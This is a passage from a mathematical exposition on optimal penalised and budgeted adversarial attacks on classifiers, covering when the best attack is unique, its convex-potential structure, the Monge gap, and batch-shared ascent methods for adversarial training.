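which has the same value at z and −z. Its second derivative at zero is 1/4 − 2λ. For λ < 1/8 this is positive, so zero is a local minimum and the maxima come as a pair, a and −a. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = tanh(a/2)/(4λ), which has exactly one positive solution.

| λ | Input with a tie | Optimal endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.08 | 0.71 and −0.71 |
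| 0.10 | 2.50 | 1.78 and −1.78 |
| 0.05 | 5.00 | 4.93 and −4.93 |
| 0.025 | 10.00 | 10.00 and −10.00 |

At λ = 0.05, the two attacks on the input 5 move it by very different distances, but both achieve a penalised value of about 0.007. One moves the input by 0.07, which leaves the loss at about 0.007. The other moves it by 9.93, far across the decision boundary, which raises the loss to 4.935 but incurs a penalty of 4.928.

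The short move is better for inputs slightly above 5, and the long move is better for those slightly below. The attack map T therefore jumps from −4.93 to 4.93 as x increases past 5, and it sends no input to a point between those values. In this example, only one input has a tie at each λ, and the next section shows that ties are always rare in this sense.

Gradient ascent is also no longer guaranteed to find the optimal attack when λ is below the threshold. Starting from x = 4.5 with λ = 0.05, it converges to a local maximum at 4.38, where the penalised value is 0.012. The optimal attack is at −5.46, where the penalised value is 0.504.

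At λ = 1/8 exactly, the attack is still unique for every input. The curvature of this loss reaches 1/4 only at zero, so the objective is never flat over an interval, unlike in the quadratic example.

### The same question with a budget

For the budgeted attack, the condition involves the gradient at the clean input. If the loss has curvature bound L within the ball ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε and

ε < ‖∇ℓ(x)‖/(2L),

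then the optimal attack is unique and lies on the surface of the ball. The proof turns the budget into a penalty.

Within the ball, the gradient differs from ∇ℓ(x) by at most Lε, so its length is at least ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ − Lε, which is greater than Lε. The gradient is therefore never zero, so any maximum z* lies on the surface. The gradient at z* must point straight outwards, because otherwise the attacker could raise the loss by moving along the surface or inwards. Hence ∇ℓ(z*) = 2λ(z* − x), where λ > 0 is the multiplier. Comparing lengths gives 2λε = ‖∇ℓ(z*)‖ > Lε, so λ > L/2.

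At this λ the penalised objective is strongly concave on the ball, and its gradient is zero at z*. Any other point z in the ball therefore satisfies

ℓ(z) − λ‖z − x‖² < ℓ(z*) − λε².

Since ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε, it follows that ℓ(z) < ℓ(z*).

The factor 2 in the condition cannot be improved. For example, if the loss near the clean input (0, 0) is z₁ − z₁²/2 + z₂²/2, the gradient there has length 1 and L = 1. For ε up to 1/2, the best attack is (ε, 0). For any larger ε, there are two best attacks, both with z₁ = 1/2 but with opposite values of z₂. At ε = 1 they are (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), and both raise the loss by 0.75, while the attack straight along the gradient raises it by 0.5.

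The condition comes from optimisation theory and is older than research on adversarial examples. Polyak (2001), in *Convexity of Nonlinear Image of a Small Ball with Applications to Optimization*, proved it for minimisation and also gave an algorithm, which for an attacker becomes

z_{k+1} = x + ε∇ℓ(z_k)/‖∇ℓ(z_k)‖.

Each step starts from x and moves a distance ε in the direction of the latest gradient. The first step, which uses the gradient at x, is the Euclidean fast gradient method. After that, the error shrinks at each step by a factor of at least (‖∇ℓ(x)‖ − Lε)/(Lε). This bound is 3 when ε is half the permitted maximum and falls to 1 at the maximum.

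Mehouachi and Jabari derive the same iteration and the same threshold for adversarial training. They use these results to explain GradAlign, a training method that encourages a network's gradients at the clean input and at a randomly perturbed copy to point the same way. This alignment makes the one-step attack a better starting point for the iteration. If the gradient after the one-step attack points in exactly the same direction as the gradient at the clean input, the iteration stops there, because the next step leads to the same point. Mehouachi and Jabari assume that the loss is convex in the ball to show that the optimal attack lies on the surface. Polyak doesn't need that assumption, because the gradient cannot reach zero within so short a distance.

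Polyak derives the result from a theorem about maps with several outputs, which says that a smooth map sends a small enough ball to a convex set. The theorem could also cover an attacker with side constraints, such as having to raise the loss without raising a detector's score. It relies on the ball being round. A linear map sends the ball to an ellipsoid, whose boundary is still curved, and a slight nonlinearity is too weak to make that shape nonconvex.

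If the budget limits the largest pixel change, the "ball" is a cube, and its flat faces mean that even a linear loss can have more than one optimal attack. For example, if the loss doesn't depend on one pixel, the attacker can change that pixel by any permitted amount without affecting the result. With a Euclidean budget, the optimal attack doesn't change that pixel, because doing so would use up distance. *An extension of the Polyak convexity principle with application to nonconvex optimization* (Uderzo, 2017) extends the theorem to uniformly convex sets, which include the balls of every p-norm with p strictly between 1 and infinity, but not the cube.

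Outside the range the condition covers, a budget and a penalty can behave differently. In the running example, the loss always increases as the input decreases, so the budgeted attack is x − ε and is unique for every ε, even though the condition only covers ε below 0.013 when x = 5. The penalised attack moves the same input by at most 0.07 when λ > 0.05 and by at least 9.93 when λ < 0.05, so no value of λ reproduces a budget of 3.

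### When the classifier's parameters change

During adversarial training the classifier changes at every step, and the attacks change with it. Let θ stand for the parameters, and suppose that changing them from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the gradient ∇ℓ at any fixed input by at most M‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Sinha and colleagues prove that the optimal attack on each input then moves by at most

M‖θ₁ − θ₂‖/(2λ − L).

(The denominator is γ − L in their normalisation.) The old objective has zero gradient at the old attack, so the new objective's gradient there has length at most M‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Because the new objective is strongly concave, its gradient grows by at least μ = 2λ − L per unit of distance from its peak. The new peak is therefore at most M‖θ₁ − θ₂‖/μ away from the old attack.

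The running example shows the difference this makes if its classifier has an adjustable threshold b, initially 0, so that its margin is x − b. M is 1/4, so at λ = 0.5 the bound is 0.25/0.75 and the attack moves by at most a third of the change in b. At λ = 0.05, the attack on x = 5 jumps from one side of the boundary to the other as b passes zero. The training gradient jumps too, because the derivative of the loss with respect to b is 0.007 at one attack and 0.993 at the other. A tiny change in b can therefore make this input over a hundred times more influential in the next update.

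When λ > L/2, such jumps cannot occur. The gradient of the penalised worst-case loss φ with respect to θ equals the gradient of ℓ at the attack, with the attack held fixed, because the attack maximises the penalised loss and moving it slightly has no first-order effect. The attack changes gradually with θ, so this gradient does too, and φ is smooth in θ. Sinha and colleagues show that stochastic gradient descent on φ reduces the average squared gradient in proportion to 1/√T over T steps, the usual rate for smooth non-convex problems. If each attack is only approximately optimal, this adds an error that stays fixed during training. Both the error and the smoothness bound grow without limit as λ approaches L/2.

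In one experiment, Sinha and colleagues drew points from a two-dimensional normal distribution, labelled them by whether they lay inside a circle, and trained two versions of a small network. With exponential linear units, the chosen penalty made the attacker's objective strongly concave over the training data, and the learned boundary was symmetric around the centre, whereas the boundary learned with ReLUs, which offer no such guarantee, was lopsided. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the objective was strongly concave for 98% of the training images at the penalty they used. Neither result establishes whether the condition can hold for large networks with stronger attackers, and Sinha and colleagues treat their method as a heuristic when λ is small.

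### Convex losses with a linear score

For simpler classifiers, whether a best attack exists and whether it is unique are separate questions. *Optimal Transport Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Blanchet, Murthy and Zhang, 2018) studies losses of the form q(β·x), as in logistic regression, where β·x is a linear score and q is a convex function of one variable. Moving an input at right angles to β adds to the distance moved without changing the score, so the attacker moves only along β. The search for an attack is therefore one-dimensional, however many features the input has.

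If the largest second derivative of q is M_q, the curvature bound of the whole loss is L = M_q‖β‖², and the condition for uniqueness is again λ > L/2. The growth rate of q for large |u| is κ, defined as the infimum of the s for which q(u) − su² is bounded above. An optimal attack exists whenever λ > κ‖β‖², and κ is never more than M_q/2. When λ is between κ‖β‖² and L/2, every input has an optimal attack, but some may have several.

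This gap is as wide as possible for the logistic loss. That loss grows only linearly, so κ = 0 and an optimal attack exists at every positive λ. For the squared error (y − u)², κ = 1 and M_q = 2, so the thresholds are equal.

Blanchet and colleagues mainly study a shared budget, where λ is the multiplier. If λ lies between the thresholds, a worst-case distribution still exists, but it may have to split the mass at a tied input. Suppose the dataset in the running example contains only the input 5, and the average squared distance must not exceed 9. The best deterministic attack moves the input to 2, where the loss is 0.127. A better plan sends about 9% of the mass to −4.93 and the rest to 4.93, which uses the same budget and gives an average loss of 0.457. The multiplier is 0.05, the value at which these two endpoints tie.

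At the lower threshold, λ = κ‖β‖², a worst-case distribution may not exist. For example, let the clean input be 0 and the loss be u² + 1 − √(1 + u²), which is convex and has κ = 1. With a budget of ρ on the average squared distance, the attacker can move a fraction ρ/R² of the mass to a distance R, which gives an average loss of roughly ρ − ρ/R. The average loss increases with R and approaches ρ but never reaches it. Blanchet and colleagues note that this behaviour is common when the penalty for moving mass is proportional to distance and the loss is convex with bounded slope, because the attacker gains by moving smaller amounts of mass over larger distances. It cannot occur if the input range is bounded.

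A small budget avoids both problems, because the multiplier rises as the budget falls. Blanchet and colleagues prove that if q is twice differentiable, and the data and β meet some conditions, the worst-case distribution is unique for every sufficiently small budget. As the budget grows within this range, each input moves along a straight line and never turns back. In their two-dimensional logistic regression example, the two classes moved in opposite directions, each towards the wrong side of the boundary, until more than half of the points were misclassified.

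For a general loss with curvature bound L, the argument for the Euclidean ball gives a threshold of G/(2L) on the root-mean-square distance the attacker's budget allows, where G is the root-mean-square length of the gradient over the clean dataset. Let r be the root-mean-square length of the attacks at some multiplier λ > L/2. By the endpoint condition, the root-mean-square gradient at the endpoints is 2λr. It is also at least G − Lr, so r ≥ G/(2λ + L). This lower bound rises to G/(2L) as λ falls towards L/2. If the budget allows only a distance below G/(2L), the multiplier must therefore be above L/2, so the worst-case distribution is unique and splits no mass.

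For the inputs −1, 1 and 4 in the previous section, G is 0.450 and the threshold is 0.90. The attacks at λ = 0.5 had a root-mean-square length of 0.54, which is below the threshold, so no other attack with the same shared budget does as well.

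## What do a classifier's optimal attacks reveal about its smoothness?

Attackers who face the same loss and the same penalty λ differ only in their starting inputs, so their optimal attacks are related. The attack map T, which sends each input to its optimal attack, is the gradient of a single convex function. The attacks can therefore be used to infer the curvature of the loss, up to a limit set by λ.

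### The convex function behind the attack map

Expanding the penalty in the definition of φ gives −λ‖z‖² + 2λz·x − λ‖x‖². The last term doesn't involve z, so it can move to the other side:

φ(x) + λ‖x‖² = max over z of {2λz·x + ℓ(z) − λ‖z‖²}.

For each fixed z, the expression in braces is a linear function of x plus a constant, with slope 2λz. A maximum of such functions is convex, however irregular ℓ may be. Dividing by 2λ gives the potential

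ψ(x) = ‖x‖²/2 + φ(x)/(2λ).

At x, the linear function for z = T(x) attains the maximum, and everywhere else it lies on or below it. Hence

ψ(x′) ≥ ψ(x) + T(x)·(x′ − x) for all x′.

A vector with this property is a subgradient of ψ at x. Where ψ is differentiable, its only subgradient is its gradient, so T(x) = ∇ψ(x), or

T(x) = x + ∇φ(x)/(2λ).

Comparing this with the endpoint condition T(x) = x + ∇ℓ(T(x))/(2λ) gives ∇φ(x) = ∇ℓ(T(x)), so the slope of φ at the starting point equals the slope of ℓ at the endpoint. In the running example at λ = 0.5, the attack moves the input from 1 to 0.659, where ℓ has slope −0.341, so φ also has slope −0.341 at 1.

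All this assumes that a best attack exists. *Compensated Convex Based Transforms for Image Processing and Shape Interrogation* (Orlando, Crooks and Zhang, 2020) uses the same φ to process images and requires that ℓ(x) ≤ A₁‖x‖² + A₂ for some constants with A₁ < λ. The penalty then outgrows the loss, so φ is finite. If ℓ is also continuous, some z attains the maximum. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues show that a loss with bounded slope has a best attack at every λ > 0. They also show that the attacker can break ties so that T is measurable, which is needed to average over a distribution.

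The 0–1 loss satisfies the growth condition with A₁ = 0, but it is not continuous. An optimal attack still exists if inputs on the decision boundary count as errors. If they count as correct, some inputs have no optimal attack, because the attacker can always cause an error with a slightly smaller perturbation. In that case, φ is still finite and ψ is still convex.

For inputs with a bounded range, such as pixels, one can set ℓ to −∞ outside the range. The growth condition then holds, and T is still the gradient of ψ. However, the endpoint condition may fail for attacks that stop at the edge of the range.

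### Ties are kinks in φ

The penalised worst-case loss φ is differentiable at x exactly when x has a single optimal attack. If x has two optimal attacks, both are subgradients of ψ at x. A differentiable function has only one subgradient at each point, so ψ is not differentiable at x, and neither is φ.

Now suppose that T(x) is the only optimal attack on x. Applying the subgradient inequality once at x and once at a nearby point x′ gives

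T(x)·(x′ − x) ≤ ψ(x′) − ψ(x) ≤ T(x′)·(x′ − x).

If the loss is continuous, any limit of the attacks T(x′) as x′ approaches x is an optimal attack on x. Since x has only one optimal attack, T(x′) approaches T(x). The gap between the two bounds therefore shrinks faster than ‖x′ − x‖, so ψ has gradient T(x) at x.

The running example at λ = 0.05 has a tie at x = 5, between the endpoints −4.93 and 4.93. Since φ′(x) = 2λ(T(x) − x), the slope of the worst-case loss φ is 0.1 × (−4.93 − 5) ≈ −0.993 just left of 5 and 0.1 × (4.93 − 5) ≈ −0.007 just right of it. The loss itself is smooth everywhere and has a slope of about −0.007 at 5, so just left of the tie a small change in the input affects the worst-case loss about 150 times as much as it affects the loss.

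For any loss that meets the existence conditions, almost every input has exactly one optimal attack, even for ReLU networks. This follows because a convex function that is finite everywhere has bounded slope on every bounded region, so by Rademacher's theorem it is differentiable except on a set of zero volume. Orlando and colleagues add that the exceptional set is rectifiable, which means roughly that it fits on countably many surfaces with one dimension fewer than the input space. In one dimension, there are at most countably many exceptional inputs.

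This holds for a λ chosen in advance. A shared budget can fix λ at the value that produces a tie, as it did in the previous section for a dataset containing only the input 5. If the data have a density, tied inputs have zero probability at any λ. For a loss with bounded slope, the average squared distance then changes continuously with λ, so the attacker can use up a budget without splitting the mass at any input. For example, suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a short interval around 5. Only inputs below the tie at 1/(4λ) make the long move. As λ falls, the tie moves up through the interval, and inputs start making the long move one at a time.

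### Reshuffling the endpoints saves nothing

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that T is cyclically monotone for any loss that has optimal attacks. Take inputs x₁, …, x_k and any permutation σ of their indices. Since T(x_i) is optimal for x_i, it does at least as well as the endpoint of any other input:

ℓ(T(x_i)) − λ‖T(x_i) − x_i‖² ≥ ℓ(T(x_σ(i))) − λ‖T(x_σ(i)) − x_i‖².

Now add these inequalities over all i. Both sides contain the same losses in a different order, so the losses cancel and leave

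Σ‖T(x_i) − x_i‖² ≤ Σ‖T(x_σ(i)) − x_i‖².

For two inputs u and v, the result reduces to (T(u) − T(v))·(u − v) ≥ 0. The proof doesn't use gradients or the condition λ > L/2.

By Rockafellar's theorem, a map is cyclically monotone exactly when its values are subgradients of some convex function, so having this property is equivalent to having a potential ψ. Gribonval and Nikolova (2018) prove in *A characterization of proximity operators* that every such map is also the optimal attack map of some loss, though that loss may have to equal −∞ away from the endpoints. (They minimise half the squared distance plus a function of the endpoint, which is the attacker's problem if that function is −ℓ/(2λ).) Cyclical monotonicity is therefore the only condition that an optimal attack map has to satisfy if nothing is known about the loss.

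Gribonval and Nikolova also show that a continuously differentiable map on an open convex region is an optimal attack map exactly when, at every point, its Jacobian (the matrix of its partial derivatives) is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues.

The test gives different results for two attacks from the earlier sections. The first-order penalised attack x + ∇ℓ(x)/(2λ) has the symmetric Jacobian I + H/(2λ), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ. If ℓ never curves downwards at a rate above 2λ, this Jacobian has no negative eigenvalues, so the attack is optimal for some loss, though usually not for ℓ.

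The fast gradient method x + εg/‖g‖, where g = ∇ℓ(x), has Jacobian

I + (ε/‖g‖)(I − gg^T/‖g‖²)H,

which is symmetric only where g is an eigenvector of H. With more than one input dimension this usually fails, and then the fast gradient method isn't an optimal penalised attack for any loss or any λ. Moving every input the same distance generally leaves some reshuffling that would shorten the total squared distance.

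### The Monge gap

For an arbitrary attack map T on data with distribution P, the amount that reshuffling could save is the Monge gap:

M(T) = E‖T(X) − X‖² − W(P, Q),

where Q is the distribution of T(X) and W uses squared distance. On a dataset of N inputs,

M(T) = max over σ of (2/N) Σ (T(x_σ(i)) − T(x_i))·x_i.

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when T is cyclically monotone on the data.

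Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues show that an attack T with Monge gap M(T) falls short of the optimal average penalised value by at least λM(T). The optimal value is the same for an attacker who chooses a distribution and whose penalty is λ times its Wasserstein distance from the data distribution P. That attacker could choose Q, the distribution of T(X), and achieve the same average loss as T with a penalty of only λW(P, Q). The penalty for T is λE‖T(X) − X‖², which is λM(T) larger. An optimal attack has no shortfall, so its Monge gap must be zero, which gives a second proof that it is cyclically monotone on the data.

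In the running example with λ = 0.05 and inputs 4 and 6, the optimal attack sends 4 to −5.97 and 6 to 5.97, with an average squared distance of 49.7. Swapping the two endpoints gives the same losses but raises the average squared distance to 73.6. The swapped attack has a Monge gap of 23.9, so it falls short of the optimum by at least 0.05 × 23.9 ≈ 1.2. The bound is exact here because undoing the swap gives the optimal attack.

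The Monge gap depends only on the starting points and endpoints, so an auditor with no access to the classifier can prove that an attack is suboptimal, but not that it is optimal. For example, an attacker who leaves every input in place has a Monge gap of zero, but on the inputs −1, 1 and 4 at λ = 0.5, the attacker's average penalised value is 0.12 below the best possible.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compare their result with Brenier's theorem, which concerns two given distributions P and Q. If P has a density and both distributions have finite second moments, the transport from P to Q with the smallest average squared distance is a map, the gradient of a convex function. In an attack, the attacker also chooses Q. Cyclical monotonicity is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an optimal attack, although it is sufficient for optimal transport between fixed distributions, because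 a cyclically monotone map can be the optimal transport to a badly chosen Q. But the result for attacks needs no density and holds for any finite dataset.

If P does have a density, the two results together imply that the optimal attack is the Brenier map from P to the worst-case distribution. That distribution alone therefore determines the attack on almost every input.

Gai, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *OTAD*, use transport maps to build a defence against attacks, and they note that such a map can be discontinuous when the region it has to fill isn't convex. At λ = 0.05 the attacker leaves the interval between −4.93 and 4.93 empty, which splits the remaining region into two pieces. A map from a connected set of inputs onto both pieces has to jump, as this one does at x = 5.

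### From the curvature of the loss to the map, and back

The endpoint condition can be solved for the starting point:

x = T(x) − ∇ℓ(T(x))/(2λ).

An endpoint z therefore comes from the input z − ∇ℓ(z)/(2λ). Suppose the curvatures of ℓ lie between −m and L, with L below 2λ. The Jacobian of this inverse map is I − H/(2λ), whose eigenvalues lie between 1 − L/(2λ) and 1 + m/(2λ). Inverting them shows that T multiplies the distance between any two inputs by a factor between

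2λ/(2λ + m) and 2λ/(2λ − L).

An optimal attack moves neighbouring inputs apart where the loss curves upwards and closer together where it curves downwards. The loss in the running example only curves upwards, so m = 0, and L = 1/4. At λ = 0.5, the attack must therefore multiply the distance between two inputs by a factor between 1 and 4/3. For example, the inputs −1 and 1 are 2 apart and their endpoints are 2.52 apart, a factor of 1.26. At λ = 0.13, just above the uniqueness threshold of 0.125, the upper limit is 26. The attack stretches distances by this factor in the immediate neighbourhood of the input 1.92, whose endpoint is 0. Below the threshold, the endpoint jumps as the input changes, instead of moving rapidly but continuously.

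The same calculation shows that where ℓ has curvature κ at the endpoint, φ has curvature 2λκ/(2λ − κ) at the starting point. The penalised attacker thus makes downward bends gentler and upward bends sharper. At λ = 0.13, the greatest curvature of φ is 6.5, 26 times that of the loss.

The upper limit on stretching also has a converse. Gribonval and Nikolova prove that a cyclically monotone map has slope bound S if and only if it is the attack map of a loss whose upward curvature is at most 2λ(1 − 1/S). *Characterizations of inexact proximal operators* (2026) restates one direction of this result. Substituting S = 2λ/(2λ − L) into the curvature bound gives back L, so the two bounds are equivalent. Moreau first proved the case S = 1, where the loss is concave if and only if its attack map never moves two inputs further apart.

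The map also contains the gradient of a differentiable loss. If an attack ends at z and started from x, then

∇ℓ(z) = 2λ(x's displacement) = 2λ(z − x),

provided that z isn't at the edge of the permitted range. Somebody who knows λ and observes that the input 1 moves to 0.659 at λ = 0.5 can conclude that the loss has slope −0.341 at 0.659. Without λ, only the direction and relative sizes of the gradients are available, since doubling both the loss and λ leaves every attack unchanged.

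The attacks on all inputs also determine the loss at their endpoints, up to one constant. The map T determines ∇φ almost everywhere, and therefore φ up to a constant, and the loss then follows from ℓ(T(x)) = φ(x) + λ‖T(x) − x‖². This works even when the endpoints form separate pieces. At λ = 0.05, for example, the input 5 has two equally good attacks, ending at −4.93 and 4.93, so the losses at those two points differ by exactly the difference between the two penalties, 4.928.

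Knowing the optimal attacks on only some of the inputs may leave more than one constant in the loss undetermined. Gribonval and Nikolova illustrate this with a map that is defined only for numbers below 0 or above 1 and leaves each of them in place. If an attacker behaves this way, the attacks are consistent with a loss that is constant on each side of the gap. The two constants can differ by at most λ, because with a larger difference the attacker could do better by crossing the gap.

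### Losses with the same attacks

The endpoints of optimal attacks determine nothing about the loss where no attack ends. The parabola λ‖z − x‖² + c opens upwards and has its lowest point at z = x. If we start with c large enough that the parabola lies above the graph of ℓ, and lower c until the two touch, then c equals φ(x) and the points of contact are the optimal attacks on x. If a valley in the loss bends upwards more sharply than the parabola, the valley's sides stop the parabola before it reaches the bottom, so no optimal attack ends there.

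The surface that these parabolas trace out from above is

ℓ̄(z) = min over x of {φ(x) + λ‖x − z‖²}.

This is the attacker's transform applied a second time, with the signs reversed. The result ℓ̄ is the smoothed majorant of ℓ, which is the smallest function that is at least ℓ everywhere and has upward curvature at most 2λ, in the sense that λ‖z‖² − ℓ̄(z) is convex. The penalised attacker achieves the same worst-case loss with ℓ̄ as with ℓ. The proof has four parts.

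1. By definition φ(x) ≥ ℓ(z) − λ‖z − x‖², so φ(x) + λ‖x − z‖² ≥ ℓ(z) for every x. Taking the minimum over x gives ℓ̄ ≥ ℓ.
2. Choosing one particular x in the minimum gives ℓ̄(z) − λ‖z − x‖² ≤ φ(x) for all z. An attacker who faces ℓ̄ thus gets at most φ(x), and gets at least φ(x) because ℓ̄ ≥ ℓ.
3. Subtracting λ‖z‖² from ℓ̄(z) leaves the minimum over x of φ(x) + λ‖x‖² − 2λx·z. This is a minimum of linear functions of z plus constants, so it is concave, which is the required curvature bound.
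4. Let h be any other function with h ≥ ℓ and upward curvature at most 2λ. At each point z₀, some parabola λ‖z − x₀‖² + c touches h from above. It also lies above ℓ, so φ(x₀) ≤ c, and therefore ℓ̄(z₀) ≤ c + λ‖x₀ − z₀‖² = h(z₀).

Orlando and colleagues describe the majorant both through the double transform and as an envelope of parabolas. In *The inverse problem for Hamilton-Jacobi equations and semiconcave envelopes*, Esteve and Zuazua (2020) obtain the same kind of envelope by solving a differential equation backwards and then forwards in time.

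Convex analysis explains why the second transform may not return the original loss. The convex conjugate of a function f is f*(y) = max over z of {y·z − f(z)}. With f(z) = λ‖z‖² − ℓ(z), the first formula of this section becomes φ(x) + λ‖x‖² = f*(2λx). A convex function equals the conjugate of its conjugate exactly when it is closed, a mild continuity condition (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*). If ℓ curves upwards too sharply somewhere, f isn't convex, and conjugating it twice returns the largest closed convex function below it.

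The table gives the hidden region and the majorant for three one-dimensional losses. The last one counts an error when z ≤ 0.

| Loss ℓ(z) | Where no attack ends | Majorant in that region |
|---|---|---|
| log(1 + e^(−z)), at λ = 0.05 | between −4.93 and 4.93 | 0.05(z − 5)² + 0.007 |
| max(0, z) | between −1/(4λ) and 1/(4λ) | λ(z + 1/(4λ))² |
| 0–1 loss | between 0 and 1/√λ | (1 − √λ z)² |

In the first row, the hidden region contains the decision boundary. At the boundary, the loss is 0.69 and the majorant is 1.26. Any other loss that agrees with ℓ outside the region and stays below the majorant inside it leads to the same attacks, so we can't infer from these attacks how sharply the loss bends at the boundary. In the last row, an attacker who only counts errors acts as if the loss were continuous and fell gradually to zero at the break-even distance. The majorant still has a downward kink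 at z = 0, where the attacks on all inputs between 0 and 1/√λ end. This kink is possible because only the majorant's upward curvature is limited.

When several attacks on an input tie for optimal under the original loss, the majorant ℓ̄ has more optimal attacks than the original loss does. *A proximal average for prox-bounded functions* (Chen, Wang and Planiden, 2019) proves that the optimal attacks on each input under ℓ̄ are the convex hull of the original ones. For x = 5 in the first row, every point from −4.93 to 4.93 is optimal under ℓ̄. If the original loss has only one optimal attack, ℓ̄ has the same one.

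Chen and colleagues also show that two losses have the same φ exactly when they have the same majorant. If both losses already have upward curvature at most 2λ and their optimal attacks agree on every input, they differ only by a constant. An example shows that the curvature condition is necessary. In the attacker's terms, the loss is zero outside the interval from −1 to 1 and equals −(1 + a)(1 − z²) inside it, with a > 0 and λ = 1. For every a, the attacker moves each input in the interval to the nearer end. A larger a lowers the loss inside the interval but doesn't change the attacks or φ.

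Attack maps at a given λ therefore correspond to losses with upward curvature at most 2λ, up to a constant. If every input has exactly one optimal attack under a continuous loss ℓ, then ℓ itself has upward curvature at most 2λ. Otherwise, ℓ would be below ℓ̄ at some point z₀, and the parabola that touches ℓ̄ there would correspond to an input x₀ for which z₀ is optimal under ℓ̄ but not under ℓ. By the convex-hull result, z₀ would lie in the convex hull of the optimal attacks on x₀ under ℓ, so x₀ would have more than one. This is a converse to the previous section's condition λ > L/2, except at equality, where the attack may or may not be unique.

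Chen and colleagues prove a result that implies that, for a differentiable loss, every solution of the endpoint condition is an optimal attack if and only if the upward curvature satisfies the same bound of at most 2λ.

Raising λ narrows the parabolas, so they reach further into the valleys. Orlando and colleagues show that if the gradient of the loss has a slope bound near a point, the majorant equals the loss at that point for every sufficiently large λ. But an upward crease stays hidden at every λ. For max(0, z), the hidden interval has width 1/(2λ), so it shrinks but never closes, and the majorant exceeds the loss by 1/(16λ) at the crease. We can therefore use optimal attacks on a ReLU network to detect a crease between two endpoints, and raise λ to locate it more precisely, but no optimal penalised attack ends on the crease itself.

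## How are optimal attacks found when the loss is not smooth enough?

When λ is below L/2, gradient ascent from the clean input may stop at a local maximum far from the best attack. Strong attacks on neural networks usually fall in this range, and no known fast method is guaranteed to find the best ones. Current methods share attacks between inputs, restrict the attack map to a suitable family, or replace the best attack with a random one that favours high penalised values.

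### Why λ > L/2 is rarely practical

A ReLU network generally has no finite L, so no λ meets the condition. Sinha and colleagues also prove that finding the worst perturbation for such networks is NP-hard when the budget limits the change to each coordinate. The proof, which they credit largely to earlier work on network verification, uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-term clauses has a solution. A fast exact attack that worked on every ReLU network could decide any such formula quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. If inputs must stay in a box, this NP-hard problem is the λ = 0 case of the penalised problem. The result concerns the hardest networks, so a particular trained network may be easier to attack.

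Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function doesn't by itself remove the difficulty. The function log(1 + e^(βz))/β has curvature of at most β/4, but as β grows, the function approaches the ReLU and the guarantee requires a larger λ.

In smooth networks, L is large and hard to bound. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues point out that even the slope bound K is NP-hard to compute, and that bounding the curvature is generally no easier and often harder. Using a loose upper bound on L weakens the attack. The loss can rise by at most Kr over a distance r, so the attacker's net gain is at most the maximum of Kr − λr², which is K²/(4λ). Under the condition λ > L/2, the gain is therefore below K²/(2L). If the proven bound on L is 100 times the true value, this limit is 100 times lower than it needs to be.

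When Sinha and colleagues halved λ in their MNIST experiment, the share of images without a strongly concave objective rose from 2% to more than 10%, and their method's advantage over other kinds of adversarial training became less clear.

### Separate ascent from each input

The usual response is to run gradient ascent from each clean input anyway. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues call this particle ascent, and they show with a two-dimensional example that it can fail even as a way of dividing endpoints among inputs. The loss consists of two long, narrow hills:

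ℓ(z) = 200 exp(−(z₁ − 6)²/64 − (z₂ − 2)²) + 500 exp(−(z₁ + 6)²/64 − (z₂ + 2)²).

The inputs are u = (−1, 1) and v = (1, −1), and λ is 3. The point that starts at u climbs the lower hill and moves right along its ridge, ending near (2.2, 2.0). The point that starts at v climbs the higher hill and moves left, ending near (−4.0, −2.0). The two points have passed each other horizontally, and

(T(u) − T(v))·(u − v) = −4.32.

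This product is never negative for optimal attacks, because an optimal attack map is cyclically monotone. Swapping the endpoints would keep the same losses and reduce the average squared distance by 4.32, which is the Monge gap. At λ = 3, the swap would raise the average penalised value from about 259 to 272.

The best possible average is about 405, which requires sending both inputs to the higher hill. The crossing proves that the attack is suboptimal but accounts for less than a tenth of the shortfall. Most of the shortfall arises because u's point never reaches the higher hill.

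This loss curves upwards at a rate of up to about 446, so concavity is guaranteed only for λ above 223. With λ that large, no attack could be longer than about 0.96, whereas the best attacks at λ = 3 move the two inputs by 4.7 and 5.1.

In one dimension, the moving points can't cross. Suppose the points that start at inputs x₁ < x₂ meet. At that moment the loss has the same slope for both, but the penalty pulls each point towards its own starting place, so the gap between them widens at the rate 2λ(x₂ − x₁), which is positive. The same argument works with discrete steps if the step size is at most 1/(L + 2λ), since a longer step could jump past the meeting point. In two dimensions, the points can go around each other without meeting.

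Keeping the order doesn't make an attack optimal, though. In the one-dimensional running example at λ = 0.05, ascent from 4.5 still stops at the wrong maximum.

Weak attacks also limit training. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues assume that the loss is convex in the classifier's parameters and that its gradients with respect to them are bounded. After H steps of gradient descent, the parameters averaged over those steps have a penalised worst-case loss that exceeds the best possible by at most C/√H plus the average shortfall of the attacks used in training. More steps shrink only the first term. Neural networks don't satisfy the convexity assumption, and the extension to them is a conjecture about what happens near a local minimum.

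### Sharing attacks within a batch

Attackers of different inputs face the same loss, so a good endpoint for one may also be good for another. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose two repairs, the first of which, multi-start particle ascent, uses this possibility.

1. Put all the clean inputs of a training batch into a pool.
2. For each input, choose the point in the pool with the highest penalised value, measuring the penalty from that input. Several inputs may choose the same point.
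3. Run a fixed number of gradient-ascent steps from each chosen point, and let the results form the new pool.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a few rounds, then finish with step 2.

In the two-hill example, the pool starts with u and v. The first input has a value of 34 if it stays at u and 62 if it moves to v (a loss of 86 minus a penalty of 24), so the method moves it to v. The second input stays where it is. Ascent then takes both to the higher hill, close to their best attacks.

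After the final choice, no input in the batch would do better with another input's endpoint. Adding up these comparisons, as in the proof for optimal attacks, shows that the resulting attack is cyclically monotone on the batch. The first property is stronger than cyclical monotonicity, which does not involve the loss.

If each ascent runs until it converges, the procedure also stops after finitely many rounds. No step lowers any input's value, and every round before the last raises at least one input's value from one stationary level to a higher one. The proof assumes that L is finite and the loss is real-analytic, as with sigmoid activations, so that each input has only finitely many stationary levels.

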